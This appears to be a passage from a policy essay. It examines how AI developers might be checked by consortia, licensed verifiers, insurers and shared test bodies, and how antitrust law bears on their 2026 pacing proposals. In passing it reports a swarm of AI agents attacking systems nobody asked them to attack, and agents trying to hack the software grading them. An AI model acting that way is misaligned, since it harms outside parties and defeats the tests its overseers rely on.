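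American nuclear companies built a much stronger organisation. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island plant, they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which sends teams of specialists to inspect its members' plants. Joining is voluntary, but every utility with a nuclear plant belongs. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) quotes the head of the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), who called INPO's process "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does".

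The companies have several reasons to accept this. They believe that one accident could ruin all their reputations. Devanney, who writes a blog about nuclear power, explains that they would also share the cost of an accident, because federal law in effect made nuclear plants insure one another. He adds that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to buy insurance. The NRC calls the arrangement unusual because the industry oversees INPO but also gave it the authority to press individual members to change.

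People disagree about which of these pressures matters most. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) says the system works because of the chief executives, who have to attend meetings about INPO's evaluations, and not because of federal authority. King and Lenox think INPO needed the regulator's backing. INPO had twice given the NRC its assessment of a plant, and in one case the NRC ordered a shutdown. Their explanation is more convincing, because Responsible Care also held thousands of meetings at which executives could embarrass poor performers, and those meetings had little effect.

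The United States has had no nuclear accident since INPO began, according to Camacho. But every utility joined, which leaves no outsiders for comparison, so nobody can tell how much of the record is due to INPO. Its influence also seems limited, since only one of nine companies in a government trial of new reactors belongs to its programme for reactor suppliers. The NRC plans to reduce its inspections, and its chair has defended this by citing the industry's strong safety culture. INPO also wrote part of the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, which describes American safety to other governments. If a private inspector's success persuades the government to inspect less, the inspector may lose the regulatory backing that gave its warnings force.

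AI developers would also have less reason than nuclear companies to help each other. Regulation limited competition between nuclear companies, whereas AI developers compete for the same customers and would be revealing their secrets to rivals. INPO's advice also saves its members money by helping them avoid emergency shutdowns. Even a simple shutdown costs about $10 million, by one INPO executive's estimate. But a developer that learns its model could help someone make a biological weapon has to pay for a fix and delay the release, and may never know whether doing so prevented any harm.

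### Would the threat of losing a licence keep verifiers strict?

A licensed verifier depends less on its customers than a consortium does, but it still needs their business. *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, from the research organisation Institute for Law and AI (LawAI), objects to letting developers choose and pay their verifiers because this gives verifiers a financial interest that could conflict with high standards. Similarly, Tech Policy Press argues that many of today's assessors are small and could easily come to depend on the companies whose products they examine.

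Fathom proposes to guard against capture through competition between verifiers and the threat of losing a licence. Fathom itself takes no donations from corporations, including frontier developers, which is a stricter rule than it proposes for verifiers.

Suppose a verifier has four customers that each pay $500,000 a year. It finds a serious problem at one of them and expects a 30% chance of losing that customer if it reports the problem. Reporting would then cost it $150,000 a year in expected fees. If it hid the problem and the government found out, it would lose its licence and all $2 million of its annual income. But if the chance of discovery is only 1%, the expected loss from hiding the problem is $20,000. Reporting would cost less than hiding only if the chance of discovery were above 7.5%.

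This problem has occurred in Gujarat. Under the old system there, auditors needed certificates from the pollution board and could lose them for filing inaccurate reports, and a firm couldn't audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. Auditors still lied about more than a quarter of the readings, presumably because almost nobody checked. If a regulator rechecks one report in five at random, there is a 67% chance that at least one of a verifier's five falsified reports will be rechecked. Revoking licences can discipline verifiers only if the government looks for bad work before a disaster reveals it.

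Competition doesn't solve the problem either, because verifiers compete to give their customers what they want. In Gujarat this pushed the price of an audit below the cost of doing one. Fathom's model might do better if insurers, banks and courts studied the verifiers' methods and ignored reports from careless ones. Duflo and colleagues note that auditors may also care more about their reputation when there are only a few of them, as there would be in AI, but add that recent American experience suggests reputation isn't enough without oversight.

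If verification were voluntary, developers could also avoid a strict verifier by not having one at all. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes companies opting in to earn a trusted signal and legal clarity, but a company that expected a bad report would stay out. The FRONTIER Act would prevent this for the largest developers by making verification compulsory. Fathom also wants the bill to give the government more ways to make companies fix problems before a catastrophe is imminent. Those powers would help with the weakness that Gujarat's penalties exposed, although developers would still choose who examined them.

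### Should an insurer do the checking?

LawAI would make developers buy liability insurance instead. A verifier that wrongly passes a model has already collected its fee, while an insurer that underestimates the danger has to pay the claims. The insurer therefore has a reason to examine developers carefully, charge more for risky behaviour and refuse to cover companies that won't take precautions.

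The risk of capture depends heavily on how the law is written. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) argues that a weak law would apply to many companies and many kinds of harm, require only about $100 million of coverage, and let insurers exclude catastrophes. It would also let a developer buy its policy from an insurance company that it owns, known as a pure captive. Google, for example, could then insure itself through a subsidiary and would still be judging its own models.

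Trout's preferred version would apply to a few frontier developers and a short list of catastrophic risks. Each developer would need at least $2 billion of cover from a financially strong insurer, and pure captives would not qualify. He hopes the developers would then form a mutual, an insurance company owned by its customers. If they didn't, the government could threaten to make insurance companies provide the cover jointly.

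A mutual looks like a developers' consortium, but sharing losses would give its members a different reason to watch each other. If six developers share losses equally and one causes $2 billion of insured damage, each pays about $333 million. A developer that ignored a competitor's recklessness could lose a lot of money, much as nuclear companies could. Trout reports that most of the best-known cases of insurers acting as good private regulators involve mutuals. He also warns that a monopoly insurer might resist higher standards if courts judge developers by industry norms, because better practice at one company would make the others look negligent.

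Insurance also leaves out most of the damage from a very large disaster. If a model has a one in 1,000 chance each year of causing $100 billion of harm, and its developer has $2 billion of cover, the expected harm is $100 million a year, but the insurer expects to pay only $2 million of it. A precaution that cost $10 million and halved the risk would save society $50 million but the insurer only $1 million, so the insurer would have no financial reason to demand it. Trout expects this problem to be small if the limit is high, because developers and insurers probably can't do much more to prevent a $100 billion accident than a $2 billion one. That may be true of some precautions, but it would need evidence, and a company facing the full loss would be willing to spend more on prevention.

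The people making these arguments often have a stake in them. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which provides insurance for AI, although he says it did not fund his research. The company and Fathom have both funded AVERI, an institute that Miles Brundage set up to promote independent audits of frontier AI, according to Fortune (2026). AVERI's donors also include current and former employees of frontier developers. None of this makes their arguments wrong, but laws requiring insurance or audits would create customers for insurers and auditors.

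### Can anyone price an AI catastrophe?

An insurer can only reward safer developers if it can tell which ones they are. Trout looked at how well insurers had priced other unusual risks and found that they did fairly well with dangers they knew about, even with few past losses to learn from, but badly with dangers they hadn't thought of.

| Risk | What insurers did beforehand | What happened |
|---|---|---|
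| Cyberattacks | Modelled them and excluded many of the worst cases | Claims took 32.4% of premiums in 2017, despite two major attacks |
| Nuclear accidents | Inspected each plant and capped their payments | The business has been profitable |
| Pandemics, for life insurers | Planned for a large number of extra deaths | They coped fairly well with COVID-19 |
| Pandemics, for insurers of business interruption | Did not foresee long lockdowns | They suffered heavy losses |
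| Terrorism | Covered it at no extra charge | The attacks of September 2001 cost them $32.5 billion |

The nuclear case is the most encouraging for AI. American Nuclear Insurers, a joint body set up by insurance companies, employs nuclear engineers, inspects the plants and charges more for those that do badly. Its ratings tend to agree with those of INPO and the NRC. A 1981 study inferred from premiums that insurers expected serious core damage about once in every 400 years of reactor operation. A government report had estimated once in 20,000. For 100 reactors, the insurers' rate would mean one accident every four years, compared with one every 200 years under the government estimate.

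Trout cites a 1992 study of past accidents that found the insurers' figure more accurate. That figure now looks too pessimistic, since 100 reactors running for 40 years at that rate would have had about ten such accidents, and Camacho reports none. Either the plants became much safer or the insurers had overestimated the danger. The insurers made money either way, which shows that insurance can be profitable even when its prices are a poor measure of risk.

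AI has dangers of both kinds. Insurers can already imagine a model that helps terrorists make a virus, but may not foresee how thousands of AI agents could fail together. Trout concedes that insurers might struggle to tell one developer's technology from another's. They could still base premiums on easily measured things such as how widely a company's models are used. This would discourage developers from expanding recklessly, but would give them little reason to make each model safer. Insurers could also require particular precautions, as cyber insurers do when they make customers use more than a password to log in.

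After talking with insurers, Trout expected that a few would cover up to several hundred million dollars of catastrophic AI damage, for an annual premium of 6% to 10% of the limit. A $300 million policy would cost $18 million to $30 million a year, compared with $150,000 to $1.5 million at the usual rates for cyber insurance. He thinks insurers would probably refuse to cover much more than $500 million unless the government intervened.

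Some insurers are already withdrawing from ordinary AI risks. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* recommends a national database of AI incidents to give insurers losses to study, federal help with catastrophes too large for the private market, and licensing for independent verifiers. In a LawAI post, an employee of the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company says that start-ups are competing to provide the missing coverage. A 2026 Fortune article supporting the FRONTIER Act argues that licensed verifiers would allow insurance markets to develop. Insurance and verification may therefore work better together, because an insurer needs someone to examine the model, and a verifier's report matters more when an unfavorable one raises the premium.

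Car insurance offers one model of independent testing. American car insurers fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which crash-tests cars and publishes the results. The manufacturers neither choose the tester nor pay it, and the insurers benefit from safer cars because they pay for accidents. Joint funding also solves a problem that Trout identifies in competitive insurance markets. If one insurer pays for safety research, its competitors can use the results without sharing the cost, so insurers fund too little of it. A shared institute spreads the cost across all insurers, much as a collecting society spreads the cost of monitoring.

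The car institute has two advantages over an AI version. It can buy the cars it crashes, while an AI institute couldn't buy an unreleased model. Car crashes are also common, so insurers can compare the ratings with real claims. An AI institute funded by insurers could learn from claims for frequent, moderate losses, such as agents deleting files or leaking customers' data, but it would have much less evidence for judging the risk of a catastrophe.

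### Talking to outside evaluators

A checker with the right incentives can still miss a problem if the people who know about it won't talk. Suppose a developer's safety researcher tells an outside evaluator that the company ran an important test on an older version of its model. The company then fires the researcher for breaking its rules on sensitive information, and the researcher replies that talking to the evaluator was part of the job.

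A developer has good reasons to stop its staff from carelessly passing on secrets, but an evaluator needs those staff to be able to answer awkward questions. If the developer alone decides afterwards which conversations were acceptable, cautious employees will say less than they should. The evaluator's contract could prevent some of this by listing what staff may disclose and to whom, and by naming an outsider to settle disputes before anyone is fired.

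### Rules for choosing and paying checkers

The evidence from Gujarat favours a system in which developers neither choose nor directly pay their verifiers. A public official could assign verifiers from a licensed list and pay them a fixed fee from a fund that all the developers pay into. If six developers each paid $2 million a year, the fund would have $12 million, enough for six examinations at $1.5 million each, with $3 million left for rechecks.

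Gujarat had hundreds of plants and dozens of audit firms, so random assignment was easy. AI has few developers and few teams qualified to check them, and some of those teams will have worked for the developer or its competitors. The official would have to exclude teams with a conflict of interest and then choose at random from the rest. Changing the verifier every year would also waste what it had learned about a developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where getting to know a client is expensive. A verifier could serve a three-year term, as long as the developer could neither end it early nor decide whether to renew it.

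Rechecking is harder for AI than for pollution. A second team can take another sample of dirty water, but two competent teams might honestly disagree about whether a model could help someone make a weapon. A second team can at least repeat a random selection of the tests and see whether the results match. The official could also give verifiers a model with a deliberately planted dangerous flaw. Duflo and colleagues mention a similar theoretical proposal, in which an employer secretly changes the conditions and sees whether the inspector reports the change.

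Verifiers should earn a bonus for accuracy, as Gujarat's auditors did, and not for finding faults. A verifier paid $50,000 for every danger it reported would soon report trivial ones. Gujarat's bonus was modest, at 17% above the average fee, but auditors who did badly earned up to 22% less than average.

Nobody has tested these rules on AI, and the Gujarat experiment doesn't show which of them a legislator could safely leave out. Responsible Care and INPO do suggest that the results have to reach someone outside the industry who can impose a penalty. Compulsory insurance could add a financial penalty, provided developers can't insure themselves. Under California's SB 813 and the July version of the FRONTIER Act, which is still a bill, the developer would choose its verifier. Congress could change that in the federal bill without creating another institution, because the official who would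 license the verifiers could also assign them and collect the fees.

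## Would shared safety bodies protect today's leading developers?

A shared safety body could protect established firms from new competitors even if all its reports were accurate, because a company with one model and a few customers may pay nearly as much for safety checks as Google does. ASCAP once kept out rivals with exclusive contracts and blanket fees. Established AI developers could keep out rivals by setting expensive rules, designing tests around their own products, keeping safety knowledge to themselves, or agreeing to compete less.

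### The same bill for a small company and a large one

Suppose the law requires audits, records and extra staff that cost any developer $5 million a year. Most of this cost is fixed, because examining a model takes about the same amount of time whether it has a thousand users or a hundred million.

| | Small developer | Large developer |
|---|---|---|
| Annual revenue | $50 million | $5 billion |
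| Compliance cost | $5 million | $5 million |
| Cost as a share of revenue | 10% | 0.1% |
| Profit before compliance, at 20% of revenue | $10 million | $1 billion |
| Cost as a share of that profit | 50% | 0.5% |

The 20% profit margin is a generous assumption for the small company, because many young AI companies make no profit and would have to ask investors for the $5 million.

Size thresholds would spare small developers. The July version of the FRONTIER Act requires outside audits only above $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending, and Illinois's SB 315 starts at $500 million in revenue. A higher threshold also eases the burden on companies that grow past it, since a $5 million cost is 10% of revenue for a company that has just passed $50 million but 1% for one that has just passed $500 million.

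Even if the law exempts a company from audits, its customers may still require them. If banks and insurers get used to seeing audit reports from the largest developers, they may ask every supplier for one, and the exempt company will have to buy a report or lose the sale.

Pooling could make that report cheaper. If a developer would spend $3 million a year building and running its own tests but could use a shared set for $500,000, it would save $2.5 million. That is 5% of revenue for the small developer and 0.05% for the large one, so a shared body would help newcomers most, provided it charges every developer the same price.

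It could also charge in proportion to revenue, as BMI does with radio stations. If these two companies had to raise $10 million between them, the small one would pay about $99,000 and the large one about $9.9 million. But a company paying 99% of the bill will expect a say in how the body spends the money.

### Who writes the tests?

Established firms have used a safety standard to keep out a competitor before. Many American states and cities adopt the National Fire Protection Association's electrical code as law. In 1980 the association was due to vote on whether to approve plastic conduit, the pipe that protects wiring in a building. Makers of steel conduit recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal, which lost by 394 votes to 390. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), the US Supreme Court ruled that the largest steel-conduit maker was not immune from antitrust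 liability.

The concern about plastic conduit had a scientific basis, since the conduit might give off toxic fumes in a fire. The case is therefore a useful warning for AI, where people who propose a self-serving test will usually also be able to point to a real danger.

Suppose a consortium decides that a safe developer must be able to cut off any customer who misuses its model. OpenAI and Anthropic could pass by suspending accounts. A developer that publishes its model for anyone to download could not, so every such model would fail. The rule might make sense for a model that could help someone make a virus, because nobody can recall a downloaded file. For a weaker model, it would mainly remove some of the cheapest competition. Testing whether a model has the dangerous ability would apply equally to both kinds of developer.

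Members can also withhold safety findings from outsiders. The Frontier Model Forum, for example, warns only its members about jailbreaks, and small developers can't join. A newcomer might spend weeks finding a weakness that six larger companies have already fixed. Some secrecy is necessary because attackers can use jailbreaks too, but a consortium could admit newcomers based on their security instead of their size. It should also charge them what members pay, unlike the sewing-machine pool that Lampe and Moser studied.

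### When a safety talk becomes a truce

Competitors who meet to discuss safety may find that they would all prefer to compete less. Suppose two developers can each spend $1 billion to upgrade a model. If only one upgrades, it wins customers worth $1.5 billion from the other, for a net gain of $500 million. If both upgrade, neither wins any customers and each is $1 billion poorer. Each company will upgrade regardless of what it expects the other to do. Both would be better off if they agreed to wait, but their customers would get a worse product.

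But if the upgrade is dangerous, an agreement to wait protects the public. Without one, competition pushes both companies to take a risk that neither would take if it could trust the other to hold back. The agreement saves each company $1 billion whether or not the upgrade is dangerous, so outsiders can't tell from the companies' support whether the danger is real.

It helps to separate sharing safety information from agreeing to slow down, because developers that only share information can still decide for themselves how fast to move.

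| What the developers do together | What each still decides alone |
|---|---|
| Warn each other about a jailbreak | How to fix it, and when to release the next model |
| Publish results from the same test | Whether the results are good enough to release |
| Let one outside body test every model | Whether to release, unless a law requires a pass |
| Promise not to release a model that fails | When to release a model that passes |
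| Agree how fast models may improve | Little about how good its main product will be |

The first three leave competition mostly intact, and may strengthen it by letting customers compare products on safety. But rivals can learn from an unreleased model's test results how good it is and roughly when to expect it, so an outside body should hold the results until release. The fourth restricts what the companies can sell, and the fifth restricts competition directly. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) deals mainly with joint testing, shared information and pooled resources, which Felstead thinks fear of antitrust law may deter even when they would clearly do good. A contributor to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, considers an agreed pause the most serious form of the problem.

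### The companies ask for an exemption

In September 2026 the leading developers' position moved from the top of that table towards the bottom. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, called on the industry to slow the improvement of its models (Amodei, 2026). One reason was that AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors. The other was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet.

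Amodei's plan has three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators, such as METR, the kind of access an employee has. Anthropic committed to this on its own and doesn't need anyone's permission to do it. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Third, governments would seek a deal with authoritarian states. Amodei acknowledged that some of the coordination in the second step was "legally challenging" and would need government support.

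Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two federal antitrust agencies, responded within days. He did not name Anthropic and stressed that he was giving a personal opinion. But he said "all of my alarm bells go off" when companies ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption together (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). He thought such companies wanted barriers to entry that would protect their position.

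The two requests reinforce each other because, with both regulation and an exemption, the existing companies could slow down without anyone overtaking them. An exemption alone lets them agree to slow down, but a newcomer could then overtake them. Regulation may keep newcomers out, but on its own it leaves the existing companies competing among themselves.

According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, AI companies had approached both Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. This went well beyond the narrow waiver for certain safety conversations that Amodei had described in his essay. The administration later dismissed the request as "moat-digging", meaning building a lasting barrier against competitors.

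Critics outside the government agreed with Ferguson about the companies' interests. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can produce a race to the bottom, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public.

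This is a reason for care, but it doesn't settle whether slowing down is a good idea. Amodei could be right about the danger and his plan could still entrench Anthropic, because a rule's effect on newcomers depends on what it requires of them. Motives matter more for predicting how the companies would use an exemption, and their use of it would depend on how much it allowed.

Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, have a much narrower bill on sharing information about threats. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators had at one point secured a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies in the annual defence policy bill. That effort began before Amodei's essay. In August, *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (Schnabel and Crane, 2026) had already supported a proposed bill to keep antitrust law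 from deterring legitimate work on AI security. An exemption that covers only warnings about attacks would give the companies little cover for a truce, since a company that receives a warning is still free to release whatever it likes. The exemption would help newcomers more if companies had to share warnings with any developer able to protect the information.

At the end of September, President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Each company can take those steps on its own.

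Amodei has also argued for legislation. In June, he called for binding tests of frontier models, modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration's rules for aircraft. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing of the frontier. If Congress set the pace, the companies wouldn't need to agree on it privately, which would remove most of the antitrust problem. The entrenchment problem would remain, because a law can shut out newcomers as effectively as a private agreement can.

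### Buist v. Anthropic

On 18 September 2026, four consumers filed a class action in federal court in northern California against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They allege that the four companies agreed to slow the improvement of competing products, which would violate section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against agreements that restrain trade. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* describes the plaintiffs as AI users in Florida and California. According to AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026), the alleged harm was to paying subscribers.

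Section 1 applies only to agreements, so the plaintiffs would have no case under it if each company had slowed down for its own reasons, even if the results were similar. They have no leaked emails or confidential witnesses, and rely on the executives' public statements. They allege that the companies "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". As Stan (2026) explains in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, they treat Amodei's essay as an offer. Two days later Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company did not intend to wait for an exemption or legislation. The next day its policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that it had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

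These statements may not describe one agreement, which is the weak point in the argument. A company can support slowing down in principle without promising to do it, and Lehane's remark may have referred to the planned standards body, which could test models without controlling how fast companies develop them. If a court treated work on shared tests as evidence of a pact to slow down, developers would have good reason to avoid both.

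The plaintiffs use Amodei's remark about needing a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were taking a legal risk. They don't allege that the safety concerns are fake. Using the remark this way gives other companies a reason to keep quiet about their legal doubts, which is unfortunate because the public learns more from a company that asks permission openly.

The plaintiffs want an injunction, a jury trial and treble damages, or three times the harm they prove. If ten million subscribers each lost $2 worth of quality a month for six months, the harm would be $120 million and the award would be $360 million. No ruling had appeared by early December 2026.

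### What can developers do without an exemption?

Developers could probably do most of the useful joint safety work without an antitrust waiver. Evan Miller, an antitrust lawyer, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that they have more room for such work than the argument over a waiver suggests.

Courts would probably judge joint testing under the rule of reason. The Supreme Court took that approach in *BMI v. CBS*, partly because the songwriters were jointly selling something none of them could sell alone. Developers could say the same of a safety report that lets a hospital compare six models on one scale, but an agreement to slow development would be harder to describe as a new product.

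The companies would have to defend a slowdown by arguing that competition itself is dangerous, and the Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's code of ethics barred engineers from discussing fees with a client until the client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that price competition would lead to careless design and unsafe buildings. The Court answered that Congress had already chosen competition, and that under the rule of reason courts judge whether an agreement restrains competition, not whether the public would be better off with less of it.

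The engineers' ban covered all their work, whether or not it was dangerous. A court might be more lenient toward a promise to hold back one model until its developer fixes a known flaw. But a general limit on progress is similar enough to the engineers' ban that developers would be unwise to rely on a court treating the two differently.

A company can describe its plans to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to sue. The rules for modern patent pools took shape partly through such letters in the 1990s. The FTC gives similar advisory opinions. But a business review letter doesn't bind a court or prevent the department from later deciding to sue, and it wouldn't have stopped the consumers in *Buist*.

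General guidance would help companies that can't wait for a letter. The two agencies withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024. Another article in Lawfare suggests that they reinstate and update the guidelines to signal that they would judge good-faith safety research under the rule of reason.

Congress also passed a law on joint research in 1984, the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, and later extended it to joint production and standards bodies. It requires courts to judge joint research ventures under the rule of reason. If the members notify the Justice Department and the FTC within 90 days of signing their agreement, anyone who sues over the disclosed conduct can recover only the actual harm. In the subscriber example, this would cut the companies' maximum damages from $360 million to $120 million.

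The law covers experiments, testing and the exchange of research results, so a joint evaluation project should fit. It doesn't generally cover a venture that restricts its members' other research, as an agreement on pace would. The Justice Department challenged a similar arrangement in 1969, when it accused the main American carmakers of using a joint research agreement to delay equipment that reduced air pollution. The carmakers, who settled without a trial, had pooled their work on a safety problem, as the AI companies say they want to do.

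Congress extended the law to standards bodies in 2004. To qualify, a body needs open procedures, a balance of interests, decisions by consensus and a way to appeal. The protection covers the body but not the companies taking part. A standards authority run by three developers might not qualify, but it could if it gave smaller developers, customers and independent researchers a real say. That would also make it harder for the three developers to write tests that suit their own products.

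The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked a panel of antitrust experts whether an agreement to slow or coordinate the release of new AI capabilities needs special protection. The Chamber is a business lobby and chose the experts itself, so the answers show a range of professional opinion but not how common each view is. Most of the experts opposed a formal exemption but saw value in guidance from the agencies.

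The experts differed more in their reasons than in their conclusion. One thought a standards organisation might work under existing law. Another wanted regulation in advance, believing that the major developers had shown they don't act on the incentive to keep people safe. A third cited the *Professional Engineers* case and objected to letting agencies accept less competition in exchange for safety at all, since other industries would then ask for the same treatment for other good causes. That expert also preferred guidance to a statute, partly because outdated guidance is easier to change or withdraw. The two-cent royalty that lasted until 1978 supports this point. A fourth was willing to consider either an exemption or guidance for any explicit coordination, to prevent a slippery slope.

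### Rivals choose a yardstick

A common limit on AI requires a way to measure AI, and the first serious attempt to choose a measure led to a disagreement within a week. On 30 November 2026, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that developers agree on how far AI may exceed human ability. A company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that the suggested measure was perplexity, which is based on how well a model predicts text.

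To calculate perplexity, researchers give the model a passage and record the probability it assigned to each word that actually came next. For N words,

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

If a model gave the first word a probability of 1/2 and the second 1/8, their product is 1/16 and the perplexity is 4. The model's average uncertainty was the same as in a choice among four equally likely words. A better model that gave both words a probability of 1/2 would score 2. Because better models score lower, a limit on capability would be a minimum score.

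Perplexity is inexpensive to measure and doesn't require a panel of experts to judge the answers. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December in Anthropic's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to work on the problem, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also thought using it would push developers towards reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for completing tasks.

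Kaplan's objections are strong. A model can learn to break into computers through practice without getting better at predicting the next word of a newspaper article, so a limit on perplexity would not restrict that skill. Reinforcement learning can also teach a model to cheat for its reward. In the incident that alarmed Amodei, the agents had tried to hack the software grading them. A limit meant to make AI safer might therefore encourage the training most likely to cause that behaviour.

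The choice of measure also affects which companies benefit. A company that owes its lead to better text prediction would reach the limit sooner than one that relies more on reinforcement learning. Each may favor the measure that suits it even in good faith, because engineers tend to trust the measures they have built their work on. Open disagreement between rivals gives some protection against a measure that suits only one of them. It protects smaller developers less, because a measure could suit both OpenAI and Anthropic and still be unfair to everyone else.

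The form of a limit may matter more to newcomers than the measure it uses. A single ceiling for all companies is much better for competition than a cap on how fast each company can improve. Suppose the leading model scores 100 on an invented scale and a newcomer's scores 60. Under a ceiling of 110, the newcomer can catch up. Under a cap of 10% improvement a year, if both companies improve as fast as allowed, the leader reaches 161 after five years and the newcomer 97, and the newcomer never closes the gap.

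OpenAI proposes a ceiling that rises for companies that can show adequate safeguards. The leading developers will reach the ceiling first and will have had the most practice at showing their safeguards. If they also sit on the body that decides which safeguards are adequate, they will decide when the ceiling rises for their competitors.
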